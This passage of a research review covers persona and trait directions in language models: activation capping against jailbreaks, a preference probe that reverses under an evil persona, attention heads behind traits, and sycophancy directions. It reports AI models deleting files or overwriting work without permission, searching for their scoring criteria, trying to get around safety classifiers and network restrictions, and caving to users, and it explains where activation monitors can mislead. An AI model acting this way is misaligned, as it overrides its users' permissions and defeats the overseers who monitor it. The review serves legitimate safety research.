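$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{v}}\cdot\min(\hat{\mathbf{v}}\cdot\mathbf{h}-\tau,\;0)$$

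If the projection is at least $\tau$, the minimum is zero and the activation does not change. If the projection is lower, the formula adds just enough of the axis to raise it to $\tau$. Removing the minimum and setting $\tau$ to zero turns the rule into directional ablation.

In the toy example, reversing the evil direction gives (−0.6, 0, 0.8), which points towards kindness. The activation (1, 4, −2) has a projection of −2.2 on this reversed direction. With a threshold of 0.45, halfway between the evil and kind averages, capping moves the activation to (−0.59, 4, 0.12). Capping leaves a typical kind answer, with a projection of 1.7, unchanged.

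The researchers had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to see a useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections across their role-play and Assistant answers, and reported that the Assistant's average projection was about the same. Because the axis runs from the average role to the Assistant, one would expect the Assistant's average to lie above most of the role-play answers, though a skewed distribution might explain the result.

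Capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved performance. Many harmful answers remain, since a 60% cut from a success rate of 65% leaves about 26%. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

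The researchers then replayed several conversations that had gone badly. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. With capping, Llama gently suggested seeking contact with other people, and later in the conversation it recognised the user's suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress. These are individual cases with simulated users, and they involve open models that had no reasoning training and were much less capable than frontier models.

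Beckmann and Butlin replayed a conversation that draws Qwen 3 32B into a persona called Aura, and capped the activations only while the model was writing. This was enough to keep its answers near the Assistant persona. Capping barely changed the projection on the user's tokens, so the axis there seems to reflect the user rather than the persona the model is playing. The model's own tokens are therefore the better place to measure the axis when monitoring a model.

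### A preference direction shared with an evil persona

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents what a model prefers. Their work provides evidence on whether an evil direction makes the Assistant itself more malicious or brings out a different character.

The researchers offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and recorded which task the model chose. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more the model prefers the task. They then trained a linear probe to predict utilities from the activation at the end of the user's message. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the actual utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. They gave the models no persona during this training, so the probe learned only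 from the Assistant's choices.

Next they gave Gemma a prompt that described a character named Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. His utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have predicted his choices about that badly. But when the researchers applied the probe to activations recorded under the evil prompt, its predictions had a modest correlation of +0.243 with his utilities.

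In another test, the researchers took 500 harmful requests, wrote a benign request on the same topic for each, and gave the model answers that complied. Under the Assistant persona, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower than the benign ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model that only encodes text, scored the harmful versions lower under both personas (by 3.23 and 1.01 points), so the wording of the conversation alone doesn't easily explain the reversal. The reversal was clean only in Gemma at the end of the supplied answer. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen, the gap shrank but the harmful versions still scored lower.

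The direction also controlled Gemma's choices. The researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of another. As they raised the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical activation length, the model's average chance of choosing the first task rose from about 5% to 95% across six prompted personas. They could also make the evil persona choose a benign task, which counts against the idea that the direction merely represents obedience to the persona prompt.

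When Gilg and colleagues added the same direction during open-ended answers, the evil persona became more evil. The Assistant showed no measurable increase in evil, but adding the direction at a strength of 5% raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

These results suggest that part of what looks like an evil disposition is an ordinary preference mechanism used by a different character. If so, steering with an evil direction could switch the model to a character that marks harm as good along the same direction the Assistant uses to mark it as bad, without the model needing a new representation of harm as attractive. This is an inference from the prompted persona, not a result about evil directions. A direct test would be to steer the Assistant with an evil persona vector and check whether the probe's scores for harmful and benign tasks reverse.

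Other evidence suggests that personas don't all share a single mechanism. Steering Qwen with the preference direction didn't work with the methods the researchers tried. When they fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist instead of prompting it to act as one, neither the Assistant's probe nor the sadist's probe predicted the other persona's utilities well (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05, respectively). A version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice was more like the prompted persona, with a correlation of 0.25 between the Assistant's probe and its utilities. Fine-tuning may therefore create a partly separate set of preferences in some models, and model size might matter too.

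Because of this reversal, a probe trained only on the Assistant can be misleading when used for monitoring. A developer might take a high score to mean that the model approves of a task, and so assume the task is harmless, when the active persona approves of it because it causes harm.

### Monitoring in developers' system cards

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using persona vectors to investigate a frontier model's behavior after the fact. The researchers took logs of internal coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. They cut each log just before the destructive act and had the model continue it. Steering with persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions.

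They then measured the same vectors in unsteered logs, where projections onto them were lower before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar sessions. Together, the steering and log results are useful because they cover both causation and prediction in realistic work. However, they concern carefulness, and none of the three vectors measures malice.

Anthropic monitored training at scale with SAE features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, then reviewed the most worrying ones by hand. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active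 while the model searched a file system for the criteria it would be scored on. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way but never used the feature readings directly as a training signal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, also covers automated monitoring of internal activations. The states it lists are unspoken awareness of misbehaving or of being tested, negative reactions, and motives for stopping a task early, none of which is a character trait. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that monitoring of internal deployment caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The card's summary describes what the model did in these incidents and doesn't mention persona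 directions.

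## In which layers and components does the direction arise?

Traits are usually easiest to read in the last third of the network and easiest to steer somewhat earlier. The most detailed study of where trait directions originate traces the directions for evil and several other traits to a few attention heads, but the result is clear only in two fairly small models.

### The most readable layers

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike et al., 2025) compares 14 personas in Llama3-8B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which have 32 layers each. The paper uses "persona" to mean a single trait or belief, and malice is not one of the 14. Five are the Big Five traits, five are ethical positions (virtue ethics, cultural relativism, deontology, utilitarianism and moral nihilism), and four are political (conservative, liberal, anti-immigration and opposed to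 LGBTQ rights).

For each persona, a language model wrote and labelled 300 statements that someone with that persona would make and 300 that they would not. The researchers ran each statement through the tested models and recorded the activation at its last token in every layer. They reduced the activations to their principal components and measured how far apart the two groups of statements lay.

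They measured separation in four ways. One measure is the distance between the centres of the two groups. The other three also depend on how spread out each group is. The silhouette score, for example, compares each statement's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 0 means the groups overlap, and the maximum is 1.

Separation was greatest in the final third of the layers, and in Llama 3 it was generally greatest in the last one, layer 31 (counting from 0). For agreeableness in Llama 3, the silhouette score rose from 0.50 in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 31, while the distance between the centres rose from 0.40 to 27.6. The distance exaggerates the improvement because every layer adds to the residual stream, so activations tend to get longer with depth, which pushes any two groups apart. The silhouette score doesn't depend on overall length, and it rose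 much less.

The researchers next searched the 4,096 numbers in Llama 3's last-layer activation for those that best distinguished each persona's statements from the rest. The five ethical positions shared 719 of these numbers, or 17.55% of the activation. The four political personas shared 386 (9.42%), and the Big Five shared 312 (7.62%). Between 15 and 57 numbers were unique to each ethical position, compared with 84 to 227 for each political persona. The sets of numbers that marked ethics and politics as whole topics overlapped by about 7%. The researchers concluded that the model represents political views in more distinct places than ethical ones.

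This overlap does not show that the ethical directions are similar. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two coordinates but are perpendicular. Cintas and colleagues also didn't steer the models. Their results concern only where a trait can be detected while the model reads someone else's statement.

### The layer where the direction turns

Izawa and colleagues looked for where the model writes the direction. They studied evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" personas in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They extracted four persona vectors per layer instead of one, from the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP. The inputs are rescaled copies of the residual stream, so they contain everything that earlier components wrote, while each output contains only what its own component adds.

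They then calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors at every pair of layers and plotted the results as a map. In the residual stream, the evil vector changes orientation gradually through the early layers. It turns sharply when attention layer 20 in Qwen, or attention layer 14 in Llama, adds its output, and then keeps almost the same orientation through the remaining layers. The maps for the other five personas have the same pattern.

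A small example shows why one layer can have this effect. Suppose the evil vector entering a layer is (1, 0) and the attention part adds (0, 3). The result, (1, 3), has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the old vector. If a later layer adds (0.5, 0), the vector becomes (1.5, 3), which has a similarity of 0.99 with (1, 3). Some of the stability after the first large turn therefore comes from the vector's length, because the same addition turns a longer vector less.

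Before the turn, neighbouring attention and MLP layers write vectors that point in opposite directions and partly cancel out, but after it their vectors are largely perpendicular.

The turn might have come from a general change in how the model processes text at that depth. To check, the researchers made the same kind of map from each model's average activations on 1,000 ordinary questions. Llama's new map had no sharp change at layer 14. Qwen's had a faint version of the persona pattern, so it is weaker evidence than Llama's.

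Finally, the researchers steered each layer's attention and MLP outputs separately while prompting the model to behave well. Steering the attention output at layer 14 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen made the traits much stronger, except that hallucination in Qwen responded best at layer 19. Steering the MLP outputs had little effect.

### Scoring the heads

The persona vectors of a layer's heads add up to the persona vector of its attention part, just as their outputs do. Let $\mathbf{u}_i$ be what head $i$ writes on average when the trait is present minus what it writes when the trait is absent. The head contribution score is the dot product of that vector with the total:

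$$s_i=\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\sum_j\mathbf{u}_j$$

Suppose a layer has three heads, which write (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0.5). They sum to (2, 1.5), and their scores are

$$(2,0)\cdot(2,1.5)=4$$

$$(1,1)\cdot(2,1.5)=3.5$$

$$(-1,0.5)\cdot(2,1.5)=-1.25$$

The scores add up to 6.25, the squared length of (2, 1.5). The sum always equals the squared length, so one can read each score as a share of the total. Here the shares are 64%, 56% and −20%, and the last is negative because the third head partly cancels the other two.

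A head can get a high score just by writing long vectors. In the example, the first head scores higher than the second, although its cosine similarity with the total is 0.80 and the second's is 0.99. Izawa and colleagues therefore ranked the heads again by cosine similarity, and the same ones came first.

In Qwen, these were heads 3, 5 and 28 of the 28 heads in layer 20. In Llama, they were heads 24, 30 and 32 of the 32 heads in layer 14. The researchers call them Style Modulation Heads. (Anyone who repeats the work should check the labels. The paper also lists a head 0 in the same Llama layer, and a layer with 32 heads cannot have both a head 0 and a head 32.)

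All three heads scored highly for all six personas. Steering any one of them raised the trait scores, and the head with the largest effect varied by persona. Hallucination in Qwen is again the exception, and the researchers steered it through heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19 in their later comparisons.

### Removing the heads

The score shows which heads write the direction, but the trait might not depend on them. To test this, Izawa and colleagues prompted Qwen to adopt each persona and set the output of the high-scoring heads to zero. This deletes everything a head writes, whereas directional ablation deletes only the part along one direction. They started with the high-scoring heads in layer 20, then added those in layers 15 and 19, and finally those in layers 24 and 18, where steering had little effect.

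Removing the attention heads in the first three layers sharply reduced trait scores, and then removing those in the last two layers barely changed them. Removing random heads did not cause a similar drop. Coherence and general knowledge held steady throughout, so the scores did not drop merely because the model broke down. Results for Llama were similar.

The random heads are the more convincing comparison, because the traits were already weak by the time the researchers reached layers 24 and 18, leaving less to remove. The experiment is also some evidence against the paper's claim that only three heads govern personas, since the traits kept weakening as the researchers removed heads in two further layers.

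### Coherence collapse

The practical reason to look for these heads is that steering the residual stream can make a model's answers less coherent. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell when they strongly amplified or suppressed a trait, but it fell sooner and more steeply with amplification.

In one example, they told Qwen to be humorous and asked how to recycle household items:

| Steering strength | Humour score | Coherence score |
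|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |

The prompt had already made the model very funny, so the first increase in steering strength added only 3 points of humour, while coherence fell by 33 points. At a strength of 2, the answer consisted largely of the word "like". Other personas stayed more coherent under steering. In a similar example, a passionate answer still scored 91.9 for coherence at a strength of 1.

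Standard tests of a model's abilities did not detect the collapse in coherence. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test declined, but only after coherence had. One plausible reason is that MMLU requires only a single letter, whereas in a long answer each odd word becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up.

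A later study, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), suggests that the problem extends beyond MMLU. Raj steered four models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, and chose steering strengths that lowered scores by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. Some of these settings still damaged abilities that the three tests didn't cover. The 1-point limit was also unreliable. On new questions, only 37.5% of the settings chosen under it both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% for the 3-point limit.

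Izawa and colleagues thought that steering the residual stream disturbs unrelated information that happens to be stored there, and that steering the heads should do less damage. They compared five places to intervene:

- the residual stream after the MLP
- the residual stream after the attention part
- the attention output, before it joins the stream
- the three heads
- the three heads together with heads that write in the opposite direction

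At each place they tried a range of strengths. They then measured how strong the trait could get while coherence stayed above a given level, and averaged the results over levels from 80 upwards. They both amplified and suppressed six personas, which gave 12 conditions for each model.

Steering the three heads worked best in 11 of the 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama, sometimes by a large margin. For amplifying humour in Qwen, steering the heads scored 60.7, compared with 29.6 for the residual stream after attention and 17.8 for the residual stream after the MLP. Adding the opposing heads usually made the results worse.

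The three losses in Llama all came from amplifying the safety-related traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Steering the residual stream after attention worked best for these traits. For hallucination, it scored 56.3 against 38.5. The one loss in Qwen also appears to have come from amplifying evil. The ranking for evil depends on the score used, though. On an alternative score that uses the lower edge of each curve, the heads came first for evil in Llama, with 6.1 against 4.7 for the stream after attention. Both scores are tiny on a scale of 100, so none of these methods was good at making a well-behaved model evil while keeping it coherent.

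The comparison may also favour the heads. The researchers seem to have intervened at layer 14 in Llama for all five places because steering attention outputs worked best there, although their earlier tests of the residual stream used layer 16. Residual steering might have done better at its own best layer. However, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) provides some independent support for using heads. It measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it, and found that steering attention heads reduced this more consistently than steering the residual stream or the MLPs.

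Depth also affects coherence. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B into answering in other languages. Strong steering in early layers severely damaged the answers, while equally strong steering in late layers left their quality stable. A coherent answer may therefore be due as much to the choice of layer as to the choice of component.

### Larger models are less tidy

Izawa and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and no single layer stood out in either model. In Gemma, steering the attention output strongly amplified traits in layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. The trait vectors, including the evil vector, changed direction sharply at several depths, which varied with the trait. In Qwen3, layers 27, 32 and 39 were effective, and the best one depended on the trait.

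Both models have heads with high contribution scores. In layer 24 of Gemma, heads 7 and 8 had clearly high scores, and steering them raised the traits. But steering head 2 also raised the traits, though its score did not stand out. In Qwen3, too, the scores only partly predicted the effect of steering. The low-compute geometric method that found the heads in the smaller models is therefore less reliable in these two.

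The researchers suggest that a larger model can spread a function over more layers. That may be right, but the two larger models, Gemma and Qwen3, also differ from the smaller ones in design. Gemma rescales activations at different points and mixes two types of attention. Qwen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. A fair test of size would compare small and large models of the same design. Until someone runs that test, "three heads in one layer" is a finding only about Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are much smaller than frontier models.

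Gemma also stayed coherent when the researchers steered attention outputs until the trait was at its strongest, so head steering had less room to improve coherence in that model.

### Readable, steerable and originating layers

Many researchers train a probe at each layer and steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) tested this method on emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes were most accurate at the last layer, 27. Steering towards joy at that layer raised an external classifier's joy score by 0.021, about the same as steering in a random direction (0.019). Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.549.

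The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold difference, compares four layers with one. A fairer comparison uses layer 18 alone, which gave an increase of 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27. With only 30 prompts, even that increase was not clearly distinguishable from zero. The pattern across all three models is more persuasive. The best steering layer fell between 48% and 74% of the way through each model, while the best layer for reading the direction ranged from 29% to 100% and, in one model, came before the best steering layer.

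It makes sense that the last layer is good for reading the direction but bad for steering with it. All the earlier layers have contributed to its output, but almost no computation remains for a changed activation to affect.

The layers reported for two model families show how far the answers can differ:

| Work | What it located | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5 7B or Omni 7B (28 layers) |
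|---|---|---|---|
| Cintas and colleagues | Easiest layer to read, 14 personas | 31 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Easiest layer to read, emotions | – | 27 |
| Wang and colleagues | Best layer to steer, emotions | – | 20 |
| Izawa and colleagues | Layer used to steer the residual stream, six personas | 16 | 20 (16 for hallucination) |
| Izawa and colleagues | Attention layer where the direction turns | 14 | 20 |

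These studies used different traits and may number the layers differently, so a gap of one layer means little. Even so, the steering layers are all closer to the turn than to the most readable layer.

Researchers choose steering layers partly for practical reasons, so steering near the turn does not prove that the trait originates there. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered evil at layer 16 and humour at layer 20 in OLMo-3-7B because those settings kept the answers coherent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering worked only in late layers, where a concept's direction lines up with the model's output vocabulary. This suggests that a layer is good for steering if a change there can reach the output, regardless of where the model computed the concept.

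The best layer for steering can change with the prompt. *Where to Steer* (2026) found that the best layer for an individual input was on average 3.8 layers away from the standard choice in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Choosing the layer separately for each input improved steerability by 55% on average. If a trait always arises in the same place, the best steering layer cannot always be that place.

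The effect of steering at one layer sometimes fades in later layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model towards happiness at a layer where probes worked well, but the effect disappeared within a few layers. It reached the output only when a range of layers was steered. The paper attributes this to self-repair, in which later layers undo a disturbance. Failure to steer a trait at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer is unrelated to the trait.

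Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, observed the stages within a single model. They prompted Gemma-2 to be sycophantic for three different reasons and examined six of its layers. The three kinds of sycophancy were most distinct at layer 18, but removing the directions that distinguished them had little effect there. Removing them at layers 22 to 26 was up to 80 times as disruptive, and the choice of words settled only around layers 32 and 33. Even the largest disruption was small in absolute terms, so the model probably has other ways to represent the same behaviour.

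The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it, just as the best layer can. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found this difference when comparing directions within the same layer. For truthfulness and sentiment, it held in 59 of 60 combinations tested across layers.

### What a successful edit can prove

It is also hard to identify the right component by steering. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) re-examined an earlier claim that 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads encode truthfulness. Steering with differences in means worked far better on those heads than on randomly chosen ones, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those 16.

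They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the attention layers of the whole model. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were as effective on their own, though a probe could not detect truthfulness well in any of the five. The chosen heads had originally done better because researchers had selected heads whose activations separated true answers from false ones, and had calculated the edit from the same activations, so other heads got a poor edit.

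The same objection applies to the steering results of Izawa and colleagues. They too used differences in means to find the heads and to steer them, and trained edits at other heads might work just as well. Their ablation results are less vulnerable to this objection because removing a head adds nothing new to the model. The fall in trait scores when the three heads are removed is therefore the strongest evidence that they matter. Successful steering mainly shows that the heads are a convenient place to intervene.

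A single direction can arise from several components. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied how a model keeps track of a running state in two algebraic tasks. One or two directions were enough to hold the state in both. In the first task, cutting one attention link removed 94% of the measured effect. In the second, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and the best route found, made up of four links, accounted for 68.7%. The evil direction could similarly depend mostly on one link in small models and on several components in large ones.

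Finding the layers where a behavior arises also does not guarantee that intervening there will control it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found the late layers where five models select a plus or a minus sign in mathematics. The same intervention at those layers worked 4% of the time in one model and 93% in another, partly because several components wrote the same information and later layers undid the intervention's effect.

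### Heads for evil or for style?

The same three heads score highly for evil, humour and passion, so they are not specific to evil. But what they write for evil may still differ from what they write for the other traits. In both of the smaller models, each head works with 128 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for different outputs. For example, a head could write (2, 0) for evil and (0, 2) for humour, contributing strongly to both traits through perpendicular directions.

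The name "Style Modulation Heads" implies that these heads control how the model says things more than what it says. The ablation results fit this reading, because ablation weakened the traits but preserved general knowledge. The amplification results fit it less well. Head steering did worst on evil and the other safety-related traits, and amplifying those traits this way sometimes damaged general knowledge and instruction-following more than residual steering did. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful answers involve more than style and depend on circuits that overlap with those used for reasoning.

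The heads might also be carrying instructions from the prompt into the answer, whatever their content, since each of the six personas came from a system prompt that described how the assistant should behave. The ablation cannot rule this out, because the researchers disabled the heads both while the model read the prompt and while it answered. The model still followed instructions in general without the layer 20 heads, so if this explanation is right, those heads would have to specialise in descriptions of character.

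Testing a model that became malicious through fine-tuning would help decide between these explanations, because such a model needs no evil prompt. If it were just as malicious after the heads were removed, the heads probably only carry instructions. A model trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, like the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Gilg and colleagues tested, would be an even better test. If its advice stayed harmful without the heads, a developer who removed them to make a model safer might get the same bad advice in a more pleasant tone.

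## Is sycophancy one direction or several?

Researchers usually extract a single direction for sycophancy, and Izawa and colleagues traced theirs largely to the same attention heads as their evil and humour directions. But sycophancy can mean agreeing with a false claim, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, or flattering the user. The evidence so far suggests that agreement and flattery have separate directions, and that agreement itself has more than one direction in some models but not in others.

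### Agreement and flattery

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built short exchanges from arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual statements. In one exchange, the user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks for the model's view. The researchers call it sycophantic agreement if the model also says 5, and genuine agreement if the user and the model both say 6. They varied flattery separately by adding phrases such as "You are brilliant" to the answers. To avoid counting ignorance as sycophancy, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when the user gave no opinion.

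They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at the end of the answer. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The flattery direction had a similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

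The split between the two kinds of agreement may have a simpler explanation than a separate mechanism for each. Suppose an activation holds two numbers. The first is $a$ if the model agrees with the user and $-a$ if it disagrees, and the second is $t$ if its answer is true and $-t$ if it is false. With equal numbers of all four combinations, difference in means gives a direction proportional to $(a,-t)$ for sycophantic agreement and $(a,t)$ for genuine agreement. Their cosine similarity is

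$$\frac{a^2-t^2}{a^2+t^2}$$

In early layers, before the model has computed whether the answer is true, $t$ is zero and the similarity is 1. Once $t$ grows as large as $a$, the similarity is 0. One direction for agreement and one for truth would therefore produce the observed pattern. Sycophancy would still have several parts, but they would be agreement, falsehood and flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

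They also steered with each direction, one layer at a time. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points, with the largest average change in another behaviour in brackets:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
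| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

In Qwen3-30B the effects began around layer 20, by which point the two agreement directions were already moving apart.

These results are more convincing for flattery than for the two kinds of agreement. The experiment could hardly have detected an effect shared by both, because the model already accepted every true claim and almost no false ones before steering. The researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement, which could not have raised genuine agreement further, and away from genuine agreement, which could hardly have lowered sycophantic agreement. A harder set of questions about common misconceptions left more room for change, because Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers. On these questions, steering with the sycophantic direction still affected mainly sycophantic agreement, though the effect was small.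 It lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points or raised it by 2.9, and changed genuine agreement by at most 0.2.

A single sycophancy vector can work even if the behaviours have separate directions, because a vector averaged over mixed examples overlaps with each of them. For example, if agreement is (1, 0) and flattery is (0, 1), their average points along (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both.

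### Giving way under pushback

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then objected to their answers. When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When it was wrong, the same objections led them to the right answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. Qwen gave way most often to a plain "Are you sure?", and Llama to a user who said the answer was upsetting.

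A model can give way to pushback about a fact or about an opinion. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, extracted a vector for each behaviour. In Gemma-3-12B the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each steered the other behaviour about as well as its own. In Llama-3.1-8B the similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector could change it by only 19. The number of directions therefore seems to depend on the model. Applying the two vectors separately in Llama also reduced opinion sycophancy more than one combined vector did, to 7% rather than 14%.

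Baez and colleagues recorded activations after the model had answered, when the text often already included a phrase like "You're right". In Gemma, a classifier given only the words of the answers did nearly as well as the probes, so the probes may have partly detected wording.

Predicting whether a model will give way is harder. Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the activation just before the second answer and scored their direction by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case of giving way above a random case of holding firm. Random guessing scores 0.5. In a pilot, the direction scored 0.81, but they tested it on the same 52 cases they had used to compute it. With 1,536 dimensions and so few cases, difference in means can separate almost any two groups. On questions not used to compute the direction, the final scores were only 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. The same procedure scored 1.0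 at detecting whether the user had objected at all, so it could find a direction when one was there.

This null result covers two very small models and one token position. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* suggests why that position might be the wrong place to look. In Gemma-3, the heads most closely linked to giving in to the user attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's objection and the model's apology. Aamir and Bin Adil took their measurement before the point where the model writes that apology.

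### Where the user's opinion takes over

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the depth in the network at which a user's opinion overrides a model's learned knowledge. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions and added an opinion that was always wrong, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. A user's claim to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, but attributing the opinion to someone else ("They believe...") reduced sycophancy.

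To follow the decision through Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to the activation at an earlier layer. They rescaled the scores $l$ of the four options so that the favourite gets 1 and the least favoured gets 0:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{l_x-l_{\min}}{l_{\max}-l_{\min}}$$

Up to layer 10, the model favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's. Between layers 16 and 19, it began to favour the correct answer when the user had given no opinion, but moved towards the user's answer when they had given one. The user's answer became dominant at about layer 19 of 32. These changes came a few layers after layer 14, where Izawa and colleagues saw trait vectors change direction in the same model.

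"Overridden" may be the wrong word, because when the prompt included an opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead to lose. The logit lens can also miss information that an early layer encodes in a form the final conversion can't decode, so the model may have computed the correct answer earlier than these scores suggest.

Wang and colleagues then swapped activations between prompts with and without the opinion. Inserting the opinion-free activation reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. They made these swaps at layer 32, the final layer, after which the model does little more than convert the activation into token scores. The swaps therefore confirm that the final layer's activation determines the answer, but add little evidence about where the sycophancy began.

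### A sceptical character instead of a sycophancy vector

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) asked whether a vector has to come from examples of sycophancy. They took existing vectors from the library behind *The Assistant Axis*. Each is the model's average activation in a role minus its average activation as the default Assistant. The paper calls these persona vectors, though they represent whole characters rather than single traits. They used three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) and three conformist ones (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator).

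The researchers compared these with a targeted vector, which they extracted from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers by the method of Panickssery and colleagues. They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. The main measure was

$$\log p(\text{user's answer})-\log p(\text{other answer})$$

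Before steering, it averaged 1.01 in Gemma, which chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time, and 3.00 in Qwen, which did so 84% of the time. Steering changed the two measures as follows:

| Vector | Gemma, log score | Gemma, rate (points) | Qwen, log score | Qwen, rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
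| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

The paper's main result is that the critical roles achieved 68% of the targeted vector's effect on the log score in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The order reverses when the effect is measured by how often the model sided with the user, with about 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. Qwen's results are also harder to attribute to the roles, because random vectors lowered its log score too and their effects varied widely. The critical roles' effect was only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average in Qwen, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma.

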